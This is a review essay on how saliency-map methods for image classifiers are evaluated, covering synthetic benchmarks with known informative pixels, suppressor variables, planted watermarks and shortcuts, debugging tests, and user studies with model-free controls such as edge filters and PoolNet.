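A linear model can solve only the first problem. The background is either independent noise at every pixel, smoothed noise, or a greyscale ImageNet photograph. For each combination of problem and background, Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images and adjusted the strength of the shapes until the models were at least 80 per cent accurate. They then compared sixteen saliency methods with four model-free controls: the Sobel filter, the Laplace filter, random scores and the image itself.

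The correct map marks the pixels of the shapes. In the linear and multiplicative problems it includes both positions, because an empty top left corner identifies the L as reliably as the L itself does. One measure is the share of a map's total score that falls on the correct pixels. Random scores would get about 12.5 per cent when the positions are fixed, and 1.6 per cent in the rigid problem, where the shapes are smaller. Another measure is how far the map's scores would have to be moved to produce the correct map.

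Many popular methods failed to clearly outperform random scores and edge filters. With smoothed noise as the background, the Laplace filter beat nearly all saliency methods in the rigid and XOR problems. This background makes the filter's task easy because smoothed noise contains hardly any abrupt changes, so the filter responds to almost nothing but the border of the shape. Clark and colleagues advise caution about the rigid problem for a similar reason, since its shapes stand out more than objects usually do in photographs. Still, losing to the filter is a poor result for a saliency method, because the method can use the trained network and the filter can't.

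In the other problems, the results varied too much for Clark and colleagues to name a best method. They also varied with the network. In the rigid problem, maps were much better for a convolutional network than for a fully connected one even where both were accurate, which would surprise users who choose a network by its accuracy.

Smoothing the noise lowered the scores of most methods. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressor variables, which smoothing creates. However, they also changed the strength of the shapes between backgrounds in every problem except XOR, so suppressor variables may not be the only cause.

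### An input that only cancels noise

Smoothing makes neighbouring background pixels similar. A pixel just outside a shape is therefore a suppressor variable, which a network can use to estimate the noise underneath the shape and subtract it.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues worked out what saliency methods do when one of two inputs is the label (+1 or −1) plus noise and the other is that noise alone.

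| Label | Noise | First input | Second input | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The second input has the same values for both labels, and the sign of the first gives the right label in only two of the four rows. Weights of 1 and −1 give the right label in all four.

The suppressor's weight can even be the larger one. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $s_1$ in the first input and $s_2$ in the second, with a correlation of $c$ between them. The weights of the best classifier then have the ratio

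$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

If the noise is three times as strong in the first input and the correlation is 0.8, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times the informative input's weight. A user who ranked the inputs by gradient would put the suppressor first.

Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives the inputs in the first row of the table scores of 4 and −3, which add up to the output of 1. Wilming and colleagues print a formula with squared inputs, which is wrong for a linear model, but they are right that the suppressor's score isn't zero. SHAP and LIME also assign importance to the suppressor. Occlusion tests would not reveal this mistake, because removing the second input changes the output in the first row from 1 to 4 and reverses the prediction in the second and third rows.

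The methods that give the suppressor a score of zero all use correlations in the training data. One of them, Pattern, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. In the table, this gives 1 for the first input and 0 for the second.

Wilming and colleagues consider it an error to give the suppressor credit. They propose that an input can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label, because people who read that an input is important tend to assume such an association. This requirement is reasonable if someone uses the map to look for signs of a disease. But a hospital that wanted to save money by no longer measuring the second input would need to know that the model fails without it. The gradient shows this dependence, while Pattern's score of 0 would mislead the hospital.

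The proposed definition also has trouble with the group's own XOR problem. The T and the L are each lighter than the background in half the images of each class and darker in the other half. Each pixel of either shape, like a suppressor, therefore has no association with the label on its own. Clark and colleagues still count these pixels as important because they built the classes from them. That is surely the right choice, but it means that testing each input separately for association with the label can't determine in general which inputs a map should highlight.

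### Artificial lesions in brain scans

In *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), from the same group, used a more realistic setting. They took brain scans of about 1,000 healthy adults and added three to five white spots to each slice. The spots resemble lesions common in ageing brains. They are either all round or all irregular within a slice, and the network has to classify each slice by the shape of its spots.

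Medical datasets are often small, so researchers usually start from a network already trained on another task. Oliveira and colleagues compared two versions of VGG-16, one trained on ImageNet and one trained to tell male from female brain scans, and retrained different numbers of layers on the lesion task. To score each map, they selected as many of its highest-valued pixels as there were lesion pixels in the slice, then counted how many of those lay inside lesions.

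The ImageNet version classified the lesions more accurately, but its maps were often worse. The difference was large for DeconvNet, and it appeared with every method when only the early layers had been retrained. Among networks of similar accuracy, those first trained on brain scans consistently had better maps. Oliveira and colleagues suspect that leftover features for objects such as cats and dogs disturb the maps.

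Individual maps ranged from very good to very poor, even though the comparison included only slices that every network had classified correctly. A doctor with a single map could not tell whether it was good or poor. Some of the poor scores, however, may result from the benchmark's design. Round and irregular lesions differ in their outline, so a network could ignore the interior, and a faithful map would then miss many of the pixels that the benchmark counts as correct.

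Oliveira and colleagues also scored the Sobel filter, the Laplace filter and an untrained network, but they discuss pre-training and draw no conclusion from these controls.

### Making sure the network uses the planted feature

A benchmark can fail if the network solves the task in a way the benchmark's designers did not foresee. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this problem in an earlier dataset that always showed dogs on one kind of background and birds on another. The correct map was supposed to mark only the background, but networks trained on these images could also classify them by the animal alone, so a map that marked the animal might have been right.

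To make the original content useless for predicting the label, they took photographs of two bird species and flipped each label with a probability of one half. Even a perfect bird expert would then be right only half the time. They then altered every photograph whose new label was positive, for example by adding a watermark. A network that reaches 95 per cent accuracy on these images must be using the watermark, because nothing else in them is related to the label.

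Besides watermarks, Zhou and colleagues used blurred margins, a darker centre, a stripe of shifted colours and a stripe of noise. They trained 100 networks, of which 70 exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. They then measured the share of each map's total score that fell in the region where the alteration could appear, which should have been close to 100 per cent. A version of SHAP did best of the five methods, averaging 69 per cent when the region covered 40 per cent of the image. Random scores would get 40 per cent in that case. The gradient, SmoothGrad, GradCAM and LIME did worse than SHAP.

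Saliency methods often did better on images with a watermark than on images without one. The network may predict "negative" whenever it detects no watermark. The watermark's absence is then the reason for the prediction, but a map can only assign scores to the pixels that are there instead. Zhou and colleagues allow for this by counting the whole watermark region as correct for both classes.

They also varied how conspicuous the alterations were, for instance by changing the size of the watermark's letters. SHAP found larger watermarks more reliably, but no other combination of method and alteration showed a consistent trend. SHAP's trend is a drawback in practice because people most need maps for the artifacts they would not notice themselves.

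When the probability of keeping a label rises from 0.5 to $r$, the birds become partly informative again. Zhou and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the credit for a nearly perfect network's accuracy, and found that the planted feature should get at least $1.5 - r$, or at least 80 per cent when $r = 0.7$. SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values, followed the expected decline for watermarks but not for the other alterations. The comparison is somewhat loose, because these Shapley values divide up the network's accuracy, while SHAP divides up the network's output for one image.

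Zhou and colleagues add that features unrelated to the label should get no credit, since relying on them can only hurt accuracy. This reasoning holds for their example, a white border on randomly chosen images, but not for suppressors, which are unrelated to the label but can improve accuracy by helping the model cancel noise in other features.

### Rules that combine several objects

In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the network needs only one feature. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar tested more complicated rules in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2022). Their images are black with up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. Under a simple rule, the label is 1 if the large box is present. Under one of the complex rules, the small box decides the label if the large box is present, and the letter decides it otherwise. Kim and colleagues checked every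 combination of objects and found that the networks had learned the rules almost perfectly.

A map counts as successful if more than half of its total score lies on the relevant objects. Under simple rules, most methods succeeded on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation did not. Under complex rules, the best methods barely reached the threshold on average, and in almost every case a method failed for at least one combination of objects. Integrated Gradients highlighted essentially every object in the image whatever the rule, so a user could not tell from its maps which rule the network followed.

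The black background probably explains much of the ranking. Most of the successful methods, but none of the four unsuccessful ones, multiply by the input in some way, which sets every black pixel to zero and leaves only the objects. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the worst-case scores of all methods fell far below the threshold, even under simple rules. They had included an edge filter as a control, which can also mark only the objects when the background is black.

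The gradient and GradCAM passed the model randomization test in 2018, but here the gradient was among the worst methods and GradCAM did poorly under complex rules. A method's maps can therefore depend on the network's weights without showing which objects the network uses.

The right answer is also less clear under complex rules. In an image with a large box and the letter B but no small box, Kim and colleagues count only the large box as correct, because changing the letter would not change the label. Most methods put more of the score on the letter, and 13 of 15 did worst on images of this kind. But without the large box, the letter would decide the label. Integrated Gradients starts from a black image, which has no large box, so the letter may well affect the output somewhere along the path to the full image. If it does, the method would be right to credit the letter with part of the change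 in output from the black image, even though changing the letter alone would not change the label.

### Watermarks with and without a meaning

In most of these tasks the informative pixels also stand out, so a map can score well just by marking whatever is conspicuous. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) separated informative pixels from conspicuous ones. It responded to a well-known 2019 result by Lapuschkin and colleagues, who noticed that LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses and, since the watermark was more common in one class than the other, concluded that LRP had revealed the network's reliance on it.

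Clark and colleagues made three training sets from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the first, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had the same light, translucent watermark. In the second, half of each class had it, so it was unrelated to the class. The third had no watermarks. The researchers trained convolutional networks on each set, with five random splits of the data and five starting points.

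The networks did learn different things. Clark and colleagues measured performance by the AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog image a higher "dog" score than a random cat image. Networks trained with the class-dependent watermark had an AUROC of 92 per cent on images like those in training, but only 79 per cent when the watermark no longer depended on the class. Networks trained with the class-independent watermark stayed at about 89 per cent on all three kinds of test images.

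Next they made two copies of every test image, one with the watermark and one without, and computed maps with five methods. These were DeconvNet, Integrated Gradients, two versions of LRP, and Gradient SHAP, which estimates SHAP values from gradients at random points between a baseline input and the image. The Laplace filter and the raw image served as controls. For each map, they calculated the relative importance of the watermark (RIW),

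$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{average absolute score of the watermark's pixels}}{\text{average absolute score of all pixels}}$$

An RIW of 1 means the watermark's pixels score no higher than average. The watermark covers 12 per cent of the image, so at an RIW of 1.9 it receives about 23 per cent of the total score.

On images without the watermark, the average RIW of the same pixels was between 0.97 and 1.24. The first three columns of numbers below give the average RIW for cat pictures with the watermark. The last two give the percentages of the variation in RIW that Clark and colleagues attributed to the watermark's presence in the test image and to whether the watermark had depended on the class in training.

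| Method | Class-dependent in training | Class-independent in training | Absent from training | Explained by presence | Explained by link to class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeconvNet | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 63% | 2% |
| LRP, ε-rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 67% | 3% |
| LRP, αβ-rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 54% | 3% |
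| Laplace filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 39% | 0% |
| Raw image | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 51% | 0% |

All five methods highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of network. The watermark's link to the class raised the RIW by a statistically significant amount for every method, but this effect was tiny compared with that of the watermark's presence. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied. A user normally has only one network and could not tell from an RIW of 1.8 whether it relied on the watermark to recognize dogs. The highlighted watermark in the horse pictures is therefore weak evidence of what that network had learned, although the conclusion may still have been correct.

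The RIW was highest for networks that had never seen a watermark in training. Clark and colleagues take this as further evidence that the maps mostly reflect conspicuous features of the test image. But it also shows that training affects the maps. The choice among the three training sets explained between 8 per cent (for LRP with the ε-rule) and 31 per cent (for DeconvNet) of the variation in RIW. So the paper goes too far when it describes the maps as "largely independent of the actual model".

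High scores for the watermark need not be unfaithful either. The networks trained without watermarks did worse when watermarks appeared in the test images, so their output evidently depended on those pixels. Networks trained with the class-independent watermark may have used some of its pixels as suppressors, to remove it from the animal underneath. Testing whether the maps overstate the watermark's importance would require comparing each RIW with the change in the network's logit when the watermark is added. Clark and colleagues instead compared performance on whole test sets.

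Their experiment with inverted brightness is more damaging to some methods. They stored the same pictures with 0 for white and 1 for black and trained new networks, which performed equally well. With Gradient SHAP and the ε-rule, the watermark now lowered the RIW in all three settings. With Integrated Gradients, the watermark lowered the RIW for the two kinds of network that had seen watermarks in training and made no visible difference for the third. DeconvNet still gave the watermark extra importance in every setting, and the αβ-rule did so at least for networks trained without watermarks.

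Multiplying by the input causes the reversal. The watermark is light, so its pixels have large values in the original encoding and small values in the inverted one. Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP also measure change from a baseline input of zeros, which is black in the original encoding but white in the inverted one. Changing the baseline to 1 for the inverted images would have kept it black and should have undone most of the reversal.

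The inverted images also show that the three methods that reversed are not edge detectors. Inverting the brightness only changes the sign of every edge, so the absolute output of the Laplace filter is the same for both encodings. The three methods resembled the filter on the original images because the watermark was both light and full of edges. When inversion made the watermark dark but kept its edges, their output followed brightness. DeconvNet behaved more like the filter.

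In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the overall lightness of pictures of animals and vehicles. All methods except DeconvNet gave the lightness values more importance in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, whether or not lightness had been a clue to the class in training. Multiplying by the input would also produce this pattern.

The result can't be generalized to all saliency methods, because Clark and colleagues tested only five and left out the plain gradient and GradCAM, the two that passed the sanity checks in 2018. Three of the five multiply by the input or do something close to it. The other two, DeconvNet and the αβ-rule, are modified backpropagation methods, and earlier work had already found that their maps barely depend on the class. The networks were also all small convolutional ones.

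### From built images to photographs

In a synthetic task, researchers put the information about the label in a known region, so they can measure how much of a saliency map falls on the correct pixels. They cannot measure this for ordinary photographs, where no such region is known. But the known region only shows where the information is, not which part of it the network uses. A network that recognizes a T by one of its corners solves the task just as well, and a faithful map of that network would leave the rest of the T unmarked.

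Kim and colleagues suggest treating scores on synthetic images as a rough upper limit on how well a method will do in more realistic conditions. Their results with stadium backgrounds support this, but they tried only one kind of scene. In XAI-TRIS, maps for the convolutional network did well even with ImageNet photographs in the background. It seems safer to treat failure on an easy synthetic task as evidence against a method, and success as only weak evidence that it will work in realistic conditions.

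It is also unknown how often suppressors matter in photographs. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says their effect in practice is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields, so it recommends simulations with realistic data from each field. Researchers now also use the built images to develop new methods. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) tests methods on the tetrominoes and the artificial lesions after tuning their settings on a separate part of the same data. Settings that work well for white spots on a brain scan may not suit photographs, where there is no known answer to check them against.

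Clark and colleagues concede that their group's artificial lesions may have made saliency methods look better than they are, because the lesions stand out. They call for benchmarks in which the informative pixels blend into the image. Zhou and colleagues come close to this with blurred margins, since blurring removes edges. The margins contain all the information about the label, but an edge filter would give them low scores, so a method that marked them could not have got the answer from edges alone.

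## Debugging studies and studies with users

The argument for the 2018 sanity checks was based on debugging, but passing them does not show that a method helps people find faults in a network. To test this, researchers planted faults in networks and gave people saliency maps to help find them.

### Four planted bugs

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested 15 saliency methods on four kinds of bug. To create the first, they pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images classified 97 per cent of empty skies and forests as "bird" and "dog" respectively, so it had learned the backgrounds.

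Adebayo and colleagues compared each method's maps with two ideal maps. The first put all its weight on the background and none on the animal. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it by SSIM, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the winners of the ROAR benchmark, scored below 0.08. The second was the method's own map of the empty background, with the animal's area blanked out. Every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against this second map, and the researchers concluded that the maps reveal the bug.

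The second comparison is weak evidence, because an edge filter would probably do well in it too. Bamboo stalks have the same edges with or without a dog in front of them, so the filter's output for the two pictures would match almost everywhere outside the dog. The only control was random noise, which scored close to zero.

For the second bug, they flipped the labels of 10 per cent of the training images and compared the maps of a mislabelled image with those from a network trained with the correct label for it. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all methods, so the maps would hardly help anyone find the wrong labels. The methods may not be at fault, because the network's training accuracy was about 93 per cent, which suggests that it had not memorized all the wrong labels. If it still recognized a mislabelled bird as a bird, a faithful map should look normal.

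The third bug was the model randomization test, framed as an accident in which a trained VGG-16 loses its weights from the top layer down. As in earlier experiments, the maps from Guided Backpropagation and most other modified backpropagation methods did not change when the upper layers lost their weights.

The fourth bug was an unfamiliar input. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps for Fashion MNIST images, which show clothes, between a network trained on such images and networks trained on other data. Gradient maps from a network trained on handwritten digits had an SSIM of 0.70 with those from the Fashion MNIST network, but a rank correlation of 0.001. A person looking at the heatmaps might therefore miss a mismatch that a comparison of pixel rankings would reveal.

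### What people relied on when judging a network

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog classifiers. More than 80 per cent had some experience with machine learning. Participants saw images of four dogs at a time, each with the network's prediction and a saliency map. They rated whether the network was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason for their rating.

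The researchers made the maps with the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which they chose from the methods that had done better in the randomization tests. The study therefore comes close to testing whether methods that pass those tests are useful.

Participants firmly rejected the networks with a random top layer, with random training labels, and with unfamiliar breeds. They did so because the predicted breeds were wrong, which people who know dog breeds can see without a saliency map, and they rarely mentioned the maps.

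The network with spurious backgrounds was the real test of the maps. It had learned to associate each breed with a scene, such as pugs with a highway, and participants saw it working on pictures with the same pairing, where its predictions would give little away. The average ratings were:

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
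| Spurious backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

People rated the faulty network much lower than the normal one when they saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps, but slightly higher when they saw Integrated Gradients maps. The paper's summary, that participants "fail to identify defective models using attributions", therefore seems too harsh on two of the three methods, although some people still recommended the faulty network with each method.

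It is less clear that the maps caused the difference. Every participant saw a map in every condition, so we don't know how people would have rated the networks without one. The pictures may also have made people suspicious, since they showed dogs pasted onto a highway or into an empty room. Showing the output of an edge filter in place of the maps would have tested this, because it would have marked the same backgrounds without any information about the network.

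### Faults that the user does not suspect

The participants in that study could see the backgrounds. In practice, an engineer may not know which shortcut a network has taken, and may not even have a picture that contains it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They tied one class in each dataset to a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

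To verify that the networks had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images each network had assigned to other classes. A network counted as spurious if more than 85 per cent of these images switched to the tied class. It counted as normal if fewer than 10 per cent switched, for any class and any of the three signals.

They then used SSIM to measure how closely each method's map of a tagged image resembled an ideal map that marked only the tag. A high SSIM is a correct detection if the network relies on the tag and a false alarm if the network is normal.

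| Images and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, ignores tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, relies on tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, ignores tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the maps marked the tag about as strongly whether or not the network used it, and the gradient marked it slightly more when the network did not. Either way, the maps would have seemed to confirm the suspicion of someone who already thought the network used the tag. The watermark experiments with cats and dogs had the same result.

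Guided Backpropagation, which had done worst in the randomization tests, had the highest scores for both correct detection and false alarms. A tag has sharp edges, so a method that mostly traces edges will mark it for almost any network. The blurred background has few edges, and no method scored above 0.35 on it, even for networks that relied on the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also used images without the spurious signal to compare the maps of a network trained with that signal and a normal network. For the hand X-rays, where the signal was a tag, the SSIM was 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other three methods. They conclude that none of the methods would alert a user. But by their own rule of thumb, values up to 0.4 mean only weak similarity, so the maps from those three methods did differ. The maps of two normal networks trained from different random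 weights might differ just as much, so the scores are hard to interpret without that comparison.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also evaluates explanations by whether they can expose unknown signals, and it reaches a more optimistic conclusion about some of them. But even if a measurement can distinguish a sound network's maps from a faulty one's, a user who has only one network has nothing to compare its maps with.

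Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves. They warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the predictions. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user has named in advance, such as stripes. Influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median recommendation on the same scale from 1 to 5:

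| Explanation | Normal, not warned | Spurious, not warned | Normal, warned | Spurious, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and used TCAV rejected the spurious network. SmoothGrad helped somewhat, lowering the unwarned group's median rating of the spurious network from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference. But a 3 means undecided, and an undecided tester may not stop a faulty network from going into a hospital. The medians are also rough, since the spurious network had a higher median rating than the normal one among warned participants who saw no explanation.

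Knowing what to look for may not be enough to read a saliency map correctly. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced TCAV, 50 people used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a network. They were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

### A heatmap from a detector that ignores the classifier

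None of these studies showed people a map made without the network. Such a map keeps the coloured overlay but removes the information about the network. Comparing results with and without a map measures the total effect of showing one, including the extra attention that any coloured overlay attracts.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, used PoolNet as a demanding control for saliency maps. PoolNet is a network trained to highlight the most prominent object in a picture, and it doesn't use the classifier whose prediction people are judging. If GradCAM helps people more than PoolNet does, the advantage can't come merely from highlighting the object.

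The study had 320 lay participants, half working with ImageNet pictures and half with photographs of 120 dog breeds. For each picture, they saw a ResNet-34's top prediction and its confidence, and decided whether the prediction was right. Depending on the group, they also saw a GradCAM map, a map from Extremal Perturbation (which searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the prediction), PoolNet's map, or the three most similar training pictures of the predicted class. The network classified a third of the pictures correctly and a third incorrectly, and the remaining third had been altered imperceptibly to fool it.

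| Shown with the prediction and confidence | ImageNet accuracy | Dog breeds accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| PoolNet (ignores the classifier) | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The three heatmaps did not differ significantly on ImageNet. On the dog images, people shown Extremal Perturbation heatmaps did significantly worse than people shown PoolNet's maps or no heatmap. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a heatmap usually covers a large part of the dog and doesn't show which feature separates one breed from another.

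GradCAM and PoolNet may still differ in usefulness, even though the measured difference was not significant. Each group had about 32 people, and accuracy varied by about eight points from person to person, so the true difference on ImageNet could be up to about four points in either direction.

Heatmaps did help people judge predictions on unaltered ImageNet pictures. Nguyen and colleagues weighted the results by how often easy and hard pictures occur in the dataset. An automatic rule that accepted or rejected predictions by confidence alone was right in 80.8 per cent of cases, while people who saw the confidence were right in 84.8 per cent. People who also saw a heatmap did six to eight percentage points better than the automatic rule, including the group shown PoolNet maps, which contain no information about the classifier. The PoolNet maps therefore improved people's decisions by at least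 about two points, so most of what GradCAM added may have come from drawing attention to the object.

PoolNet is not an entirely neutral control. It was built on a network trained on ImageNet, so it encodes a good deal about what ImageNet objects look like. Users shown its maps also rejected predictions more often than other users did, which raises accuracy on misclassified pictures and lowers it on correctly classified ones. An edge filter would have no ImageNet training, but it would be a poorer guide to the object.

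The study provides little evidence about the gradient, the other method that passed in 2018. Nguyen and colleagues dropped it after a pilot, along with Integrated Gradients and SHAP, because the maps were too noisy to help participants. The noise that helps a method pass the randomization test can also make its maps useless to people.

Researchers have also checked whether automatic scores predict how useful saliency maps are to people. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside a box around the object. Scores on this and two similar measures had correlations between −0.12 and 0.22 with the accuracy of people who used the maps. A map made without the model can also score well in the pointing game. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), an edge filter used as a control hit the target in 65 per cent of 200 frames, more than any saliency method that returned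 a map for all 200.

### Learning to predict the network

Judging whether a prediction is right is an odd use for a saliency map, which is meant to show what the network used. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used a task closer to that purpose. People studied examples of a network's predictions, some with maps and some without, and then predicted the network's outputs for new pictures. They saw no maps during the test, so the maps could help only if people had learned something general about the network from them.

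The researchers recruited 1,150 people online and analysed about 240 for each of three tasks, 30 in each condition. Everyone went through three rounds of five examples and seven test pictures. The usefulness of a method after $K$ examples is

$$\text{Utility}_K = \frac{\text{accuracy of people trained with maps}}{\text{accuracy of people trained without maps}}$$

If people without maps are right 60 per cent of the time and people with maps 75 per cent, the value is 1.25. The overall score combines the three rounds.

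The control group saw a "bottom-up saliency map", which is neither random nor an edge image. *Sparks of Explainability*, which restates the experiment, attributes this kind of map to Laurent Itti's work on human attention. It estimates which parts of a scene draw the eye, using local contrasts in features such as colour, brightness and orientation. Colin and colleagues included it to rule out the possibility that people with maps do better only because they are more engaged. It also rules out the possibility that highlighting whatever is conspicuous would be enough to help them.

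| Map shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

In the first task, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, snow or grass. After the last round, people with GradCAM maps predicted the network's output correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for people without maps and 61 per cent for the control group. This is the best evidence that people can learn something about a network from a saliency map that they would not learn from an arbitrary heatmap.

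The control was fairly easy to beat, however, because a map of conspicuous regions probably falls largely on the animal, which the network did not use. A model-free map that always highlighted the background might have led people to the right rule by luck. Ruling out luck would require a second network that does use the animal, and a method whose maps let people tell the two networks apart.

In the second task, the network distinguished two families of leaves that lay people can't tell apart by shape. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all helped participants significantly. Colin and colleagues suspect that the network used the veins or the margin of the leaf. These are thin lines, so an edge filter would mark them too, and it would have been a much harder control to beat than the bottom-up map.

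No method helped in the third task, where people had to predict when a network would confuse red foxes with kit foxes. Colin and colleagues' explanation is that a heatmap shows which regions of an image the network used, but not which features of those regions mattered. If the ear is highlighted in images of both species, the viewer still doesn't know whether its shape, size or colour determined the classification. In support, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that maps were less useful when the regions were more alike.

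The researchers compared results statistically with those of people who saw no maps, not with those of the control group. They write that the uninformative map made people worse, but its scores were 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94, so the harm was small and did not occur on the leaves. Methods with better deletion scores were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less useful.

### Random maps, borrowed maps and placebos

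Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, ran something close to a randomization test on people. Their 1,058 participants guessed the ages of people in photographs with help from a network's estimate. One group also saw an Integrated Gradients map from that network, a second saw a map from a different network trained on pictures whose background brightness depended on age, and a third saw random blobs near the border of the photograph, away from the face.

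People were off by 10.0 years on average on their own, and by 8.4 years when they saw the network's estimate. When they also saw a map, the error was 8.0 years with the right network's map, 8.5 with the other network's and 8.7 with the random blobs. None of these differences was statistically significant, although the experiment had a 93 per cent chance of detecting a one-year difference. People rated how understandable and reasonable the explanations seemed, giving the real maps 5.4 out of 7 and the random ones 4.7.

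Integrated Gradients maps change when the network changes, at least in their signs, but these participants saw only absolute values. The result also concerns a task in which it is obvious where to look. Chu and colleagues note that people examined the highlighted wrinkles but could not use them to improve their estimates.

More recent controls of this kind come mainly from experiments that don't use photographs. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts. Highlighting words with LIME reliably improved their decisions, but so did highlighting random words. Random highlights can't point out the important words, so at least part of the benefit must come from something else, perhaps closer reading.

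*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) borrows the placebo from medicine. Participants judged the size of a model's error from SHAP scores and other figures, either with no text, with a written explanation of the case, or with a text that a language model had written about a different case. Accuracy was 45.0 per cent without a text, 47.9 with the right one and 45.8 with the wrong one, a difference well within chance. The right text still raised confidence significantly, and the wrong text's effect on confidence was nearly significant. Saliency studies could use the same control by showing each picture with the map of another picture, which would look like a real map in every respect.

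*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy when people solved logic puzzles in stages. Seeing the AI's answer made them more accurate. Seeing an explanation afterwards, either an occlusion heatmap or a written one, made them more confident but no more accurate. This design separates the effect of the explanation from that of the advice, but without a placebo it can't show whether the explanation's content affected confidence.

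Because maps can also be partly right, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tests time-series heatmaps at graded levels of correctness. In one condition the heatmap is 70 per cent correct, covering part of the feature that the classifier uses and part of an uninformative stretch next to it. Participants first learn with feedback, then predict the classifier's output without feedback. Unlike a comparison with pure noise, controls like this could show how faithful a map has to be before people benefit.

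### Tasks in which maps helped

Defenders of saliency maps can reply that a null result on one task is weak evidence about another. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. Of the 47 that included a comparison without maps, 55 per cent found a benefit in at least one condition, 70 per cent found no effect in at least one, and 30 per cent found harm. The results depended much more on the task than on the saliency method, which made surprisingly little difference.

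Maps rarely helped people classify images, whether the images were easy or hard. Most of the studies that did find a benefit used weak controls. In *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, for example, Lu et al. (2021) gradually revealed pictures to people, starting with the regions that a saliency method ranked highest. According to Müller, people recognized these regions better than randomly chosen ones. PoolNet would surely pass that test too, since parts of an object are easier to recognize than parts of a lawn.

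Maps did help as teaching material. People who saw them while learning to distinguish similar categories did better in a later test without them. One kind of map also helped experienced chess players choose their moves, though two other kinds led them to worse choices. Müller suggests that maps are useful when the task is to locate something. A map that points to the right place can then help whether or not it is faithful to a network, but a model-free map might help equally well.

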